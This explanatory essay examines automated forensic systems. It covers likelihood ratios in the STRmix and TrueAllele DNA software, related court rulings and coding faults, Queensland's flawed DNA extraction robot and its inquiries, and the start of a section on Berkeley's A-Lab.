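Both programs report a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(evidence | suspect contributed) ÷ P(evidence | suspect did not)

The vertical bar means "given that". A ratio above 1 favours the claim that the suspect contributed, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 is no evidence either way.

Suppose a scraping from under a victim's fingernails contains DNA from the victim and one other person, and the instrument shows alleles A, B and C at one locus. The victim has two copies of C, and the suspect has one A and one B. A and B each make up 10% of the alleles in the population, and we assume that the instrument detected all of both people's alleles and no stray ones. If the other person is the suspect, these three alleles are certain to appear, so the top of the likelihood ratio is 1. If the other person is a stranger, that stranger must have one A and one B, which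 has a probability of 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02. The likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50.

Forensic scientists treat the loci as independent, so the ratios multiply. Ten loci like this one would give 50¹⁰, or about 98 quadrillion.

It is easy to misread such a number as the odds that the suspect contributed. To get those odds, one has to multiply the ratio by the odds that the other evidence gives:

odds after the DNA result = LR × odds before it

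In a recent New York case, the likelihood ratio was 1.15 million. If each of 8 million people had been equally likely to have touched the gun before the DNA evidence was considered, the odds that the defendant had touched it would then be 1.15 million to 8 million, or about one chance in eight. The starting odds were far higher because police found the gun in the boot of a car he was driving, but that information came from the police, not the software.

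The ratio also depends on the alternative explanation. In the fingernail example, suppose the defence says the suspect's brother left the DNA. Brothers often inherit the same alleles, and the chance that this brother also has an A and a B is (1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.02) ÷ 4 = 0.305, so the ratio falls from 50 to 3.3. Fenton, Jamieson and colleagues argue in *On the limitations of probabilistic claims about the probative value of mixed DNA profile evidence* (2020) that even a high ratio may not support the prosecution's hypothesis, although experts routinely report it as strong support.

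### How the programs weigh the possibilities

The example above assumed perfect data. Real samples have drop-out and uneven peaks, and the programs deal with these by considering many explanations at once. Roughly, STRmix works like this:

1. It takes the number of contributors from the analyst, and guesses a pair of alleles for each person at each locus and the amount of DNA each person left.
2. It predicts the peaks that this guess would produce, allowing for stutter, drop-out and drop-in at the rates the laboratory has set.
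3. It compares the prediction with the measured peaks, alters the guess and tries again, many thousands of times, and returns most often to the guesses that fit best.
4. It gives each combination of alleles a weight, w, according to how well it fitted, and only then brings in the suspect's profile.

The ratio at a locus is then

LR = Σ w × P(combination | suspect contributed) ÷ Σ w × P(combination | suspect did not)

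where Σ means adding up over all the combinations.

Suppose the fingernail sample shows only A and C. The second person might have two copies of A, or A and C, or A and some other allele that dropped out. Say the program gives these weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. With the same population figures, the bottom of the ratio is

0.2 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.14 = 0.064

A suspect with A and D fits only the third explanation, so his ratio is 0.3 ÷ 0.064, or about 4.7. The evidence counts slightly against him even though one of his two alleles never appeared. If the laboratory's settings had given drop-out a weight of 0.03, a tenth as much, his ratio would have been 1.1, which is almost no evidence.

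Because the search uses random numbers, two runs on the same data give slightly different answers. STRmix (2016) explains that the program allows for this by calculating a lower bound for the ratio.

### Two contributors or three

The analyst has to tell the program how many people contributed, or at least decide which numbers to consider. For the earlier sample with A, B and C, the analyst might assume three contributors.

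If the victim, the suspect and one stranger contributed, the first two already explain every peak. The stranger must simply have no allele outside A, B and C, which has a probability of (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2)² = 0.16. If the victim and two strangers contributed, the strangers' four alleles must all come from A, B and C and must include at least one A and one B. That probability is

0.4⁴ − 0.3⁴ − 0.3⁴ + 0.2⁴ = 0.011

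The subtractions remove the cases with no A and the cases with no B. The last term adds back the cases with neither, which the subtractions removed twice. The ratio is 0.16 ÷ 0.011, or about 14.5.

A suspect with two copies of A is excluded if there are two contributors, because neither he nor the victim has a B. If there are three, a stranger could have contributed the B, and the same reasoning gives a ratio of 0.07 ÷ 0.011.

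| Suspect's alleles | LR with two contributors | LR with three contributors |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 50 | 14.5 |
| A and A | 0 | 6.4 |

Over ten such loci, the first suspect's ratio would fall from 98 quadrillion to about 420 billion. The drop is this large partly because the example ignores peak heights, which would often show that a third person left little or no DNA. But the second row shows that assuming an extra contributor can turn an exclusion into support for the prosecution.

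Analysts often misjudge how many people contributed to a mixture. Judge Gopee (2025), in *People v Chartelain*, the New York case mentioned above, reports error rates that the defence attributed to the city's own laboratory. By those figures, its analysts misjudged the number of contributors in about 17% of three-person mixtures, 46% of four-person mixtures and 87% of five-person mixtures. The laboratory does not interpret samples from five or more people. It had placed two swabs from the gun in that category and judged that the third contained DNA from three people, and only the third gave a result. The defence argued that the third swab might also have contained DNA from five people, and said that analysts mistake a five-person mixture for a three-person one 17.5% of the time.

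Gopee also describes a 2023 study by Hicklin and colleagues, in which 134 analysts at 67 laboratories assessed 29 mixtures. Even analysts working under the same laboratory policies agreed only 66% of the time on whether a sample was suitable for comparison. Most of the wrong estimates of the number of contributors were too high, which earlier research had found to distort the likelihood ratio less than estimates that are too low. The judge accepted that a wrong estimate affects the accuracy of the result, but refused a hearing on the method because New York's test concerns whether scientists accept a technique, not whether an analyst applied it well.

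### What the analyst supplies

On Swofford and Champod's scale this is Level 4 work, but the human still decides a good deal of what goes in.

| Item | Who or what supplies it | What the analyst has to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Number of contributors | The analyst | How sure the number is, and how the ratio changes with another plausible one |
| The two hypotheses | The analyst | Who else could have left the DNA, including relatives |
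| Allele frequencies | A population database that the laboratory chooses | Halving the frequency of A doubles the ratio of 50 |
| Peak threshold, stutter and drop-in rates | The laboratory, from its own tests | Whether those tests covered samples like this one |
| Possible allele combinations and their weights | The program | Whether the favoured combinations look sensible beside the peaks |
| Likelihood ratio and diagnostics | The program | What the ratio compares, and which warnings mean the run failed |

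An analyst who cannot explain why a likelihood ratio rose from thousands to billions when she changed the number of contributors cannot judge the result, though she does not need to be able to write the program. STRmix's developers now sell a companion program, FaSTR DNA, that estimates the number of contributors. It may well do this better than a tired analyst, but using it also leaves to software the input that she was best placed to question.

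### The STRmix coding error

In December 2014 Queensland Health reported a case in which STRmix had miscalculated. According to STRmix, the developers issued a corrected version, 2.0.6, within a week and told all their customers. The error could occur only when the mixture contained a known person, the suspect and at least one unknown person, and the unknown person could have the same profile as the known person. This combination was unusual and arose mainly when the analyst had assumed more contributors than the peaks required.

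Forensic Science South Australia found 15 affected calculations among about 17,000 and reissued five statements containing six ratios. The largest change reduced a ratio from about 12.6 million to 500,000. Another ratio fell from 2 to 1, which means the evidence favoured neither side. ESR in New Zealand found that seven of about 3,700 profiles needed review, but it reissued nothing because it judged that the evidence had not changed significantly. The developers published no count for Queensland, where the fault was discovered. STRmix's later *Summary of miscodes* states that very few different ratios occurred "outside Queensland", so these figures may leave out the laboratory with the most cases.

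New Jersey's appeal judges gave a different account, writing that a court battle in 2015 had forced STRmix to reveal its code and that analysts had then discovered the errors. STRmix (2021) replied that some of the briefs in that case had misinformed the court. The company has an obvious interest, but its account is more believable on this point because it gives the date, the laboratory that raised the problem and the conditions that triggered the fault. So a user found this error by looking at a strange result, and a third-party laboratory had found an earlier, smaller one by repeating calculations by hand.

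By May 2024 the company had counted fifteen coding faults that could alter a ratio, most of them by less than a factor of ten. One fault appeared when a counter in the program passed 2,147,483,647, the largest number it could store. This fault could push a true contributor's ratio below 1, though the company says that most such runs failed and that the rest should show up in the diagnostics. The developers had fixed it in one series of versions, then accidentally brought it back while making the code more efficient.

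### People v. Hillary: no validation in the laboratory

In October 2011 someone strangled a 12-year-old boy in his apartment in Potsdam, New York. Oral Nicholas Hillary, who had been in a relationship with the boy's mother, became a suspect. Every DNA sample that allowed a comparison excluded him except a scraping from the boy's fingernails, for which the State Police laboratory could neither include nor exclude him. TrueAllele's result was also inconclusive. Prosecutors indicted Hillary in 2014 anyway, and in November 2015 a district attorney emailed Buckleton to ask for a statistic.

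Judge Catena (2016) writes in *The People of the State of New York against Oral Nicholas Hillary* that STRmix has six settings that each laboratory should determine from its own tests. The State Police laboratory had never run those tests for STRmix, so Buckleton took values from other sources. He set the drop-in rate to zero, although a higher rate would have helped the defendant. He admitted that validation in the laboratory itself was best practice, said he had done the "next best", and relied on the program's "forgiveness" to compensate for any inaccuracy.

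The two companies still disagree about what the scraping showed. STRmix's *The People of the State of New York versus Oral Nicholas Hillary* reports a mixture of about 100 to 1, with eleven alleles matching Hillary and none unexplained. That analysis ignored peaks below 50 units, the laboratory's validated threshold. According to Cybergenetics, Perlin, the developer of the rival program, told the court that there was evidence in Hillary's favour between 30 and 50 units, and that STRmix would have excluded him with a threshold of 30. Neither side was neutral, but the disagreement shows how one setting can determine whether a peak of 40 units from another person counts as evidence.

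Catena found that scientists generally accepted STRmix, but he excluded its result because the prosecution had not shown that it worked on this laboratory's data. The prosecution argued that it could solve this by sending the raw data to ESR, which had done its own validation of STRmix. Catena disagreed, because ESR's validation covered only data that ESR had produced. He also excluded an older statistic, the random match probability, which Buckleton himself had said did not do "a fair job for the defendant" in this case. Catena acquitted Hillary in September 2016 (Cybergenetics, *Hillary acquitted of Potsdam murder by New York judge*, 2016).

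### State v. Pickett: access to the source code

In April 2017 two men fired into a crowd in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Police arrested Corey Pickett nearby and recovered a revolver and a ski mask along his escape route. Ordinary DNA analysis linked him to the mask, but the laboratory could not interpret the swabs from the guns. Prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, whose TrueAllele software linked him to the revolver.

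No New Jersey court had yet ruled on TrueAllele, so the state had to pass the Frye test, which asks whether a method is generally accepted in its field. Perlin testified for two days. Before cross-examining him, the defence asked for the source code and the records of its development, and the trial judge refused. In February 2021 the appeal judges reversed that decision. They held that a defendant facing novel software of this kind who shows a particular need may see the code, bug reports, change logs and test records under a protective order that forbids sharing them. A judge weighs whether the request has a rational basis (including expert support), how specific it is, how the court can protect the company's property, and any other circumstances particular to the case.

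The judges gave examples of problems that code review had found in other software. New York City's medical examiner had developed the Forensic Statistical Tool and used it in thousands of prosecutions. After a federal judge unsealed its code, a 2017 review showed that the tool did not work as intended. Reviewers had also found significant errors in the code of a police breathalyser.

### The presidential advisers' limits, and whether to read code or test results

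In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) considered probabilistic genotyping promising but new. It accepted the evidence for mixtures of up to three people in which the minor contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA. The second person in the Hillary scraping supplied about 1%. PCAST also asked for independent studies of whether the method is scientifically valid and whether the software carries it out correctly. In Pickett, the New Jersey Appellate Division said that nobody had done the second kind of study for TrueAllele. In a 2021 draft review, the US measurement agency, NIST, concluded that too little data was public for outsiders to assess how reliable mixture interpretation was.

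The developers respond mainly with test results. Laboratories can mix DNA from known people, run the program and count how often it implicates someone whose DNA was not in the mixture. STRmix's developers also say that its formulas are public and that many users check the program, so any remaining errors should be small and rare. In a 2025 murder case in New Jersey, the prosecution also relied on test results. In its brief, it cited the large number of tests on samples with known answers and accused a defence expert of misrepresenting a newspaper article about STRmix's faults.

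Judge Bove (2026) made the fullest argument for testing in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, writing for the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit. Pennsylvania police had taken a gun from a bag that also held Anderson's ID. Their laboratory could not say whether the DNA on the gun matched his, and TrueAllele gave a ratio of 11.5 trillion. The defence had the algorithm, a log of code changes, access to a computer running TrueAllele, and about 27,000 other DNA profiles to test on it. The prosecution cited 42 validation studies, and Cybergenetics had run five unrelated programs on the same profiles, with similar results. Bove therefore refused to allow what he called a "fishing expedition" through the code.

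Some of that evidence is weaker than it looks. Perlin reported that TrueAllele wrongly implicated people in 0.005% of tests, compared with 2% to 6% for human analysts, but the TrueAllele figure came from a study he had conducted with Virginia's forensic laboratory. He also put the chance of error in Anderson's case at about one in 146 trillion. Nobody can run enough tests to observe such a rate, so it must be extrapolated from a model, and it cannot reveal a fault in that model. The agreement between programs is more persuasive, because separate teams are unlikely to have made the same coding mistake. But if the analyst gave all six programs the same wrong number of contributors, they could all produce the same wrong answer. Programs can also give different results. Cybergenetics reports that in a California drug case, TrueAllele gave a ratio of about one in a million and STRmix about one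 in ten. Both ratios favoured the defendant, TrueAllele's strongly and STRmix's weakly.

Tests can also miss faults that appear only in rare conditions. The developers of STRmix had never tested the combination that triggered the 2014 error. The Forensic Statistical Tool had passed its validation studies, and a federal appeals court later relied on those studies to uphold its use, according to the law firm Patterson Belknap's *Second Circuit OKs Use of Now Defunct DNA Testing Method*. Someone who reads the code can ask how the software would handle untested cases.

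But reading code doesn't produce an error rate. Anderson's lawyers cited an industry average of six errors per thousand lines, but that figure doesn't show whether any particular error matters. Test results seem a better basis for deciding whether a court should admit a program's results. The code should be available too, because disclosure under a protective order would do the company little harm and the defence has more reason than anyone to look for faults. Cybergenetics seems to have accepted part of this. In *TrueAllele Reliability Upheld in Over 50 Admissibility Challenges* (2026), the firm offers defendants both the running program and confidential access to its code. Neither would have exposed the problem in Hillary, where the program may have worked correctly but with settings from somewhere else.

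### Rulings of 2025 and 2026

Judges have mostly ruled in favor of using the software. In *State of New Jersey v. Paul J Caneiro*, Judge Lemieux (2025) refused in March 2025 to exclude results from two versions of STRmix. Gopee's ruling followed in December and Bove's in March 2026. Louisiana's Supreme Court also upheld the use of TrueAllele, and Cybergenetics' *Appellate Decisions* (2026) lists nine appeals, describing all of them as confirming that the program is reliable. That description doesn't fit Pickett, where the judges ordered access to the code without deciding whether the program was reliable.

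The main exception came in 2025, when a federal court in New York excluded DNA evidence against Tyler Johnston from a comforter that six biological relatives had used. NACDL's *United States v. Tyler Scott Johnston* summarises the reasons. The laboratory had gaps in its capabilities, the government had not given it necessary facts, and the relatives made the testing unusually complex. NACDL, the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, is supporting Johnston in the government's appeal. As the example of the brother showed, a ratio calculated against a stranger is of little use when the real alternative is a relative. Like Catena, the judge considered what one laboratory could show about one sample rather than relying on the program's general record.

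### Three levels of evaluation

Timothy Bollé, a forensic scientist then at the University of Lausanne, and his supervisor Eoghan Casey proposed that anyone using an automated forensic system should evaluate it at three levels. They had digital evidence chiefly in mind, but the levels suit DNA well. In a short talk, Bollé, in *Evaluating Results from Automated Systems in Forensic Science*, sets them out:

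- Performance: is the system fit for the question and for this kind of data?
- Understandability: does the user understand what the output means?
- Forensic evaluation: what conclusion does the output support, and on what assumptions?

Hillary's case failed at the first level, because nobody had tested STRmix on data from the State Police laboratory.

The second level is difficult, as errors in the judges' own opinions suggest. Bove wrote that a "positive" likelihood ratio supports the presence of the suspect's DNA, but every ratio above zero is positive, and only a ratio above 1 gives that support. (His statement would be correct for the ratio's logarithm.) The New Jersey judges described the ratio as comparing the probabilities that two people contributed, which is the misreading that the odds formula is meant to prevent. Gopee reported that a six-person mixture has a "0.9999 percent" chance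 of looking like five people or fewer at 13 loci, when the figure is a probability of 0.9999, or 99.99 percent. These judges had read expert submissions on the subject, while jurors may hear only an afternoon of testimony.

The third level covers what no program calculates. A ratio of 1.15 million cannot show when the DNA reached a gun, or whether the person it came from ever held the gun. Chartelain's lawyers asked for a jury instruction that the experts could not know how or when the DNA got on the gun, and Gopee left that request to the trial judge.

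Bollé's main worry is that the user currently has to do all three evaluations, and may lack the expertise and either skip them or get them wrong. He would like the systems to do some of them automatically, which he says would take some of the responsibility from the user. Automatic checks would at least happen every time, but a person would still have to be responsible for the result, because a program cannot answer for it in court. In a paper on DNA algorithms, summarised in 2026 by the Croatian news site tportal, Primorac and Božinovski ask whether that person should be the software maker, the forensic expert or someone in the justice system.

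In practice, a program's developer often testified about it. Buckleton testified about STRmix and Perlin about TrueAllele. Both understood their programs far better than a laboratory analyst would, but each had a stake in his program's reputation, and neither ran the laboratory that had produced the data.

In Hillary, Pickett and Anderson, a public laboratory declined to draw a conclusion from a sample, and the authorities sent the data to someone whose program might reach one. That is a legitimate use of the software, but it meant that an analyst who refused to report a result could not stop the analysis, because investigators could send the data elsewhere. New York did require laboratories to get approval for each method from its Commission on Forensic Science. The State Police laboratory had approval to produce data for TrueAllele but not for STRmix, and a judge had to enforce that limit.

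## Automated DNA extraction at Queensland's forensic laboratory

Queensland Health's forensic laboratory in Brisbane had been preparing DNA samples with a robot for seven years when the department reported the STRmix coding error in 2014. The robot recovered much less DNA than a person did by hand. Members of the team that tested it had raised the problem before it went into service, but the laboratory adopted the method anyway and used it until 2016. The failure became a public matter only in 2023, when the second of two commissions of inquiry examined it.

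### From the swab to the extract

Extraction moves the DNA from cells on a crime scene swab into a clean liquid. The copying reaction and the software that compares profiles can only use the DNA that this step recovers.

The laboratory's older method used Chelex-100, a resin that takes up metal ions, which would otherwise help to break down the DNA. A technician heats the sample in water with the resin until the cells burst, then spins the tube and keeps the liquid. This is quick and cheap, but dirt and dye can stay in the liquid and slow the copying reaction.

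The replacement was a commercial kit called DNA IQ, which uses magnetic beads:

1. A chemical solution breaks the cells open.
2. The technician adds beads to which DNA sticks.
3. A magnet holds the beads against the side of the tube while she draws off the liquid and washes away the dirt and protein.
4. Heat and a second solution release the DNA from the beads into a clean liquid, the extract.

A robot can do most of the DNA extraction by moving measured volumes of liquid between plates that hold dozens of samples. The laboratory chose a pipetting robot, the MultiPROBE II PLUS HT EX. DNA can be lost at every step: cells stay in the cloth, DNA fails to bind to the beads, beads go down the waste line with the wash, or DNA never comes off the beads. A technician who sees beads drifting away from the magnet can wait a few seconds before continuing, while a robot keeps to its program.

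The laboratory was changing the extraction chemistry and moving the work from people to robots at the same time, so it needed a comparison for each change. Queensland Health (2008) reported the first comparison, which found that DNA IQ, done by hand, gave results "comparable or better" than Chelex. Scientists had tested the method's sensitivity and consistency, and how it performed with substances that inhibit DNA copying, different sample materials and sizes, and mixtures. They concluded that the manual method was "suitable for verification" on the robots, which meant that someone still had to show that the robots did it equally well, and this was the purpose of Project 13.

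### What a 92% loss does to one nanogram

According to *Second report into troubled DNA lab to be handed down*, an article by Australia's national news agency, AAP, the robot yielded up to 92% less DNA than the manual technique. This is the worst figure, not the average.

A human cell contains about 6.6 picograms of DNA, so one nanogram (1,000 picograms) is the amount in about 150 cells. If a technician would extract one nanogram from a swab by hand and the robot loses 92% of it, 0.08 nanograms remain, or the amount in about 12 cells.

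The position is worse than that, because only part of the extract goes into the copying reaction. Suppose the extract has a volume of 100 microlitres and the technician uses 15. Each cell carries one copy of each of a person's two alleles at a locus, so the number of cells' worth in the reaction is also the number of copies of each allele to expect there. If that number is n and the copies are scattered at random through the liquid, the chance that an allele misses the reaction altogether is

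P(missing) = e⁻ⁿ

Walter Sofronoff, a retired judge who led the first inquiry, described the laboratory's rules in an interim report that Barnold Law's *Forensics* (2022) reproduces. Until early 2018, if a major-crime sample measured between 0.001 and 0.0088 nanograms per microlitre, staff automatically concentrated it with a filter before copying it. These rules date from just after the robot's time, so the table's last column gives only a sense of scale.

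| Loss | DNA in the extract | Concentration (ng/µL) | Copies of each allele in the reaction | Chance that a given allele is missing | Place in the pre-2018 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 ng | 0.01 | 23 | Practically nil | Above the range |
| 50% | 0.5 ng | 0.005 | 11 | 1 in 86,000 | Concentrate first |
| 75% | 0.25 ng | 0.0025 | 6 | 1 in 290 | Concentrate first |
| 92% | 0.08 ng | 0.0008 | 2 | 1 in 6 | Below the range |

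In this example, losing half the DNA hardly matters, but losing 92% ruins the profile. With 20 loci and two different alleles at each, about six of the 40 alleles would not reach the reaction. More than a quarter of the loci would be missing one allele but not the other, so someone with alleles A and B could appear to have two copies of A. Real results would be worse, because one or two copies often give a peak too low to count. A filter can concentrate the remaining 0.08 nanograms so that more of it reaches the reaction, but it can't recover the other 0.92.

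The robot would still have recovered enough DNA from a large bloodstain. If a technician could get 100 nanograms by hand, the robot would get 8, which is far more than the copying reaction needs. The loss therefore mattered for samples that had little DNA to begin with, such as skin cells on a door handle. An analyst could not have detected the loss from a single result, because a trace sample that the robot had depleted looks the same as one that never held much DNA.

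### The abstract, the data and the missing signature

An internal review by Queensland Health found that significant problems with DNA recovery and contamination were known when the laboratory introduced the method. Members of the Project 13 team had raised them.

The abstract of the Project 13 report described the outcomes of automated extraction as "comparable" to those of the manual method. Queensland Health's reviewers judged that this statement appeared, on its face, to be untrue. A reader could have found the discrepancy in the report's results, but someone who read only the abstract, as a busy manager or newly hired analyst might, would have concluded that the robot worked as well as a person. The scientists who compared DNA IQ with Chelex had used the same word in their abstract, so someone who read both abstracts would have had no reason to look further.

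The laboratory had been using the robot since 2007, but in the report on the manual method, dated August 2008, the scientists treat the robot as the next thing to verify. They may have done the experiments much earlier and written them up late, but nobody deciding on the launch in 2007 could have relied on an unfinished report.

Queensland Health's documents indicate that Vanessa Ientile, then the managing scientist, directed the laboratory to introduce the method despite the scientists' concerns. The reviewers could find no formal sign-off. Ientile left Queensland Health in mid-2008. The reviewers wrote to ask her about Project 13, but she had so far declined to comment. The department's account is therefore based on its files and does not include her reasons.

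The project scientists knew what was wrong but could not stop the launch. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, they had epistemic access without causal power. The missing signature was also a problem, because a signed approval would have named someone whom a later manager could ask, or who might have felt obliged to revisit the decision. Once the managing scientist had left, the laboratory was using a method that nobody on record had approved.

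### Nine years in use

Annabelle Bennett, the retired Federal Court judge who led the second inquiry, attributed the launch to pressure on the laboratory to process DNA faster. She found that it had sacrificed sound method for speed, according to Forensic Magazine's *Queensland Government Accepts Recommendations on 'Fatally Flawed' DNA Project*.

That explains 2007 better than it explains the following nine years, for which the reasons were probably more ordinary. Samples with plenty of DNA kept producing good profiles, so the robot appeared to work. When trace samples failed, the small amount of DNA in them was an obvious innocent explanation. Anyone who had doubts could consult the abstract on file.

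Ordinary quality control may not have helped much. Laboratories usually run a positive control, a sample known to contain DNA, alongside each batch. If the control holds plenty of DNA and the laboratory checks only whether any is recovered, it will pass even with a loss of 92%. A control with a small, known quantity of DNA, and a rule for how much of it the robot must recover, would have exposed the fault. A technician could run one in an afternoon. But if the robot had failed, she would have needed the authority to take it out of service while samples piled up, and the project team's experience in 2007 would not have encouraged her to try.

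The team had raised contamination as well as low yield. Losing DNA tends to hide whoever touched an object, which mostly helps the guilty, though it can also deprive a wrongly accused person of evidence pointing to the real offender. Contamination, in which a robot carries liquid from one sample into another, can put a person's DNA where that person never was. Press reports of the second inquiry concentrated on offenders who might have escaped.

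### The first inquiry: Sofronoff, 2022

An outsider brought the laboratory's problems to light. In June 2021 a journalist investigating a young woman's unsolved murder telephoned Kirsty Wright, a forensic biologist, and asked her to look at the DNA evidence. The Scientist's *How a Forensic Biologist Exposed a DNA Lab Scandal That Shook Australia* recounts that she was on holiday and thought the request was simple. Wright knew how the laboratory worked because she had been a reporting scientist there, but she was now a contractor for the Australian Defence Force and no longer depended on the laboratory for her job.

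The Queensland government appointed Sofronoff in 2022 to examine DNA testing at the laboratory. His interim report, in September, dealt with the concentration rule described above. In early 2018 the laboratory had adopted "option 2" from an internal review of whether automatic concentration was worth doing. It stopped routine concentration of weak samples and told police that these samples held insufficient DNA for further processing, although some would have given a profile if staff had continued.

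This fault was separate from the robot's and affected later samples. The machine might have lost the DNA from a 2012 swab, while a 2019 swab might have kept its DNA but never gone through the remaining steps. In both cases, a detective would have read that the laboratory had found nothing usable.

Sofronoff delivered his *Final Report* (2022) on 13 December. InDaily Queensland's *Start again* (2022) reported his finding that the laboratory had failed to test samples properly for years because of "grave maladministration involving dishonesty". Managers had put speed before accuracy, which he called a "scourge" that had spread to the validation of processes and equipment. The government accepted all 123 of his recommendations, promised to rebuild the service from the ground up, and considered changing the law on double jeopardy so that prosecutors could retry serious crimes.

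Sofronoff had therefore identified poor validation as a general failing, but Project 13, the clearest example, was not fully examined until the following year.

### The second inquiry: Bennett, 2023

Wright set out her case against the robot in *Introduction of a Failed DNA Extraction Method at Queensland Health*, a 32-page statement to the second inquiry. The health minister, Shannon Fentiman, announced that inquiry after speaking to Wright, according to the Canberra Times' *Inquiry finds DNA testing method fundamentally flawed*. Bennett's remit was much narrower than Sofronoff's, covering only the concerns about Project 13, and her inquiry took six weeks.

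Her main conclusion, according to AAP, was that the laboratory appeared to have introduced the method without scientifically validating it. This is a harsher judgement than finding that the validation was poor. The laboratory had run tests and written a report, but the tests had not shown that the method worked, and the managing scientist introduced it anyway.

Bennett delivered her report on 17 November 2023, and the government accepted both of its recommendations three days later. The Queensland Government (2023) stressed her finding that nothing she had seen would undermine public confidence in the laboratory's current work. That finding is reasonable, since the laboratory had stopped using the method seven years earlier, but it does not reassure people whose cases depended on samples from the years when the method was in use.

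There were 103,187 such samples, more than 11,000 for each year the robot was used. The government set up a review led by lawyers to decide which of them to retest and in what order. Putting lawyers in charge makes sense because a chemist can tell which samples probably lost DNA but not which of them could change a verdict. The laboratory was already re-examining 37,000 other cases, and AAP reported that the backlog could take three years to clear.

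Retesting works best where the laboratory kept part of the original swab or cloth and can extract DNA from it again. If only the old extract survives, newer copying kits may get more from it than the kits of 2010 did, but they can't recover the DNA that the robot lost, which was discarded with the waste.

Linzi Wilson-Wilde assessed the laboratory's methods as an expert for Sofronoff's inquiry and became the laboratory's interim chief executive in January 2023. Forensic Magazine reports Bennett's finding that she had not drawn attention to the deficiencies of Project 13 in a way that conveyed their importance. An expert reviewing many validation reports against a short deadline can easily give one of them too little weight, but the failure still got past an experienced outside reviewer whose task was to look for this kind of problem.

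### The new office

The government began remaking the laboratory with a bill in 2023, which became Queensland Parliament's *Forensic Science Queensland Act 2024* (2024). The Act's stated purpose was to ensure "high quality, reliable, independent and impartial" forensic services, mainly by creating a Director of Forensic Science Queensland to lead the service and an Advisory Council to give advice and make recommendations.

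The Director holds a statutory position, created by an Act of Parliament, so a department cannot abolish it in a reorganisation as it could an ordinary manager's post. According to the bill's explanatory text, published by the Queensland Parliament, its drafters modelled it on the laws that set up the state's Director of Public Prosecutions and its Public Guardian, and the Attorney-General is responsible for the Act. The laboratory had belonged to Queensland Health. According to AAP's *Forensic institute created to end state's DNA bungles*, it was expected to move to the justice department by mid-2024.

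According to QLS Proctor's *Inaugural forensic council invites EOI*, the Council is to monitor and review the laboratory's policies and procedures and advise the Director and the Attorney-General on them. Eleven people joined. The chair, Julie Dick, was a retired judge and former defence and prosecution barrister who had co-chaired the interim board before it. QLS Proctor's *Retired judge to chair forensic council* (2024) lists representatives of the police, the public prosecutor and Legal Aid, which funds the defence of people who cannot pay for a lawyer. Fentiman also wanted the Council to hear from victims.

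These arrangements would have changed some of what happened in 2007. A named Director is in charge of the whole service, so it should no longer be possible for a method to enter casework with nobody answerable for it. If Council members were willing to hear from staff, the project team's scientists could also have taken their concerns to the Council instead of only to the manager who was overruling them.

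The Council can only advise, however. If the Director wants to keep a robot running, Council members can object to her and then to the Attorney-General, but only she can decide to stop it. The structure also doesn't make a bench scientist's objection binding before launch. For that, the laboratory would need its own rule, for instance that no method enters casework until someone outside the project has read the data and signed off.

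QLS Proctor's *Forensic Science Director appointed* (2024) reported in September that Wilson-Wilde had been appointed the first Director. She said that the laboratory's journey would "take a number of years yet". The government gave her permanent charge of the service ten months after Bennett had faulted her account of Project 13. Continuity was a reason to appoint her, since she had been running the recovery for well over a year. But the reform seemed to call for someone with a fresh view, and it is difficult to see her appointment as meeting that need.

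### What happened to the word "independent"

When Fentiman introduced the original bill, she said that it put independence at the forefront "both now and into the future", but the word "independent" lasted little more than a year. In 2025, under a new government, a minister moved amendments to the Act during debate on a bill about domestic violence. One replaced the words "reliable, independent" with "reliable", and another altered the section on the Director's appointment (Queensland Parliament, *Domestic and Family Violence Protection and Other Legislation Amendment Bill 2025*, 2025). By September 2025 the purpose of the Act was to ensure "high quality, reliable and impartial" services.

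The practical effect may be small, because the Director and the Council are both still in the Act, and a purpose clause mostly guides how courts and officials read the rest of a law. But "impartial" means that the laboratory's scientists treat the evidence fairly, while "independent" means that nobody outside can pressure them. In 2007 the laboratory was under pressure to work faster, not to favour one side, and a rule of impartiality offers little protection against that.

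### Robots again, in 2026

In August 2026 the Queensland Government (2026) announced new DNA extraction robots at the laboratory. The robots double the number of samples the laboratory can process and greatly reduce handling by staff, and the government promised "high-quality" extraction. LabOnline's *Queensland announces two new DNA processing robots now operational at FSQ* confirms that two are in use.

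The government also reported that the backlog of untested samples from major crimes had fallen by 81%, from 11,703 in November 2024 to 2,240 in July 2026, and that the laboratory had cleared a backlog of 601 rape kits. This progress matters a great deal to victims, and leaving samples untested for years is as much a failure as testing them badly. The state had also paid for the work. Forensic Science Queensland's *Commissions of Inquiry* reports that the government committed $170 million after the two inquiries.

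These figures measure speed, though, and they come from a government that says the problem began under its predecessor. The old robot would also have done well on the same measure, because it processed more than 100,000 samples. To judge whether the reform has worked, an outsider would want to know how much DNA the new machines recover from samples of known quantity, particularly those of a nanogram or less, how that compares with a technician working by hand, and who signed the validation. If the laboratory published this information, a scientist like Kirsty Wright could check it without a journalist having to approach her first.

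## The A-Lab: a robotic laboratory that judged its own results

Queensland's extraction robot only moved liquids, and people interpreted the results. The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, also interprets its own results. Its robots mix and bake powders to make inorganic compounds, such as the oxides and phosphates used in ceramics and batteries. Its software then identifies what each powder has turned into, decides whether the attempt succeeded and chooses what to try next. The A-Lab's team, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* that the lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that none of them was new. In January 2026, the A-Lab's team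 gave up the claim of novelty in *Author Correction* but stood by most of the identifications.

### From a database of predictions to a baked powder

The targets came from the Materials Project, a public database of crystal structures with calculated energies. The team kept compounds labelled "theoretical", meaning that the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the standard catalogue of crystals known from experiment, had no entry for them. Each compound also had to be stable, meaning that no mixture of other compounds with the same overall composition has lower energy, or nearly stable, with at most 10 thousandths of an electronvolt (10 meV) per atom of excess energy.

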